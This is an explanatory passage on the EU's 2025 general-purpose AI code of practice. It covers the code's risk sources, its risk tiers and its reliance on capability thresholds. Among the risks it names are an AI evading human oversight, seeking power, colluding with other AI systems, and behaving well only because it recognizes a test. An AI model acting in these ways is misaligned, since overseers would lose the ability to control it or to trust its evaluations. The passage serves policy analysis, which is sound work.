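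The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. It lists several sources of risk that developers should consider:

| Source of risk | Examples in the code | Example on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Cyberattacks, long-term planning, evading human oversight | Being able to trace the wires |
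| Propensities | Acting against human intentions, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems | Always looking for the 1 |
| Affordances and other circumstances | Access to tools, the amount of human oversight, the number of users | Having a robot arm, or a lock on the flood button |

The code gives no formula for combining them. A developer has to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, using model evaluations and other evidence, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For that decision, the developer sets *risk tiers*, levels that call for particular precautions. The developer must define these tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or direct estimates of risk.

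Capability is therefore the only required part of the definition, much as in the companies' own thresholds. Two models with equal skills would start in the same tier even if one attacked outsiders 200 times as often in simulations. The developer could still consider the difference when estimating the risk, but would first have to show that the better-behaved model had not behaved well simply because it recognized the test.
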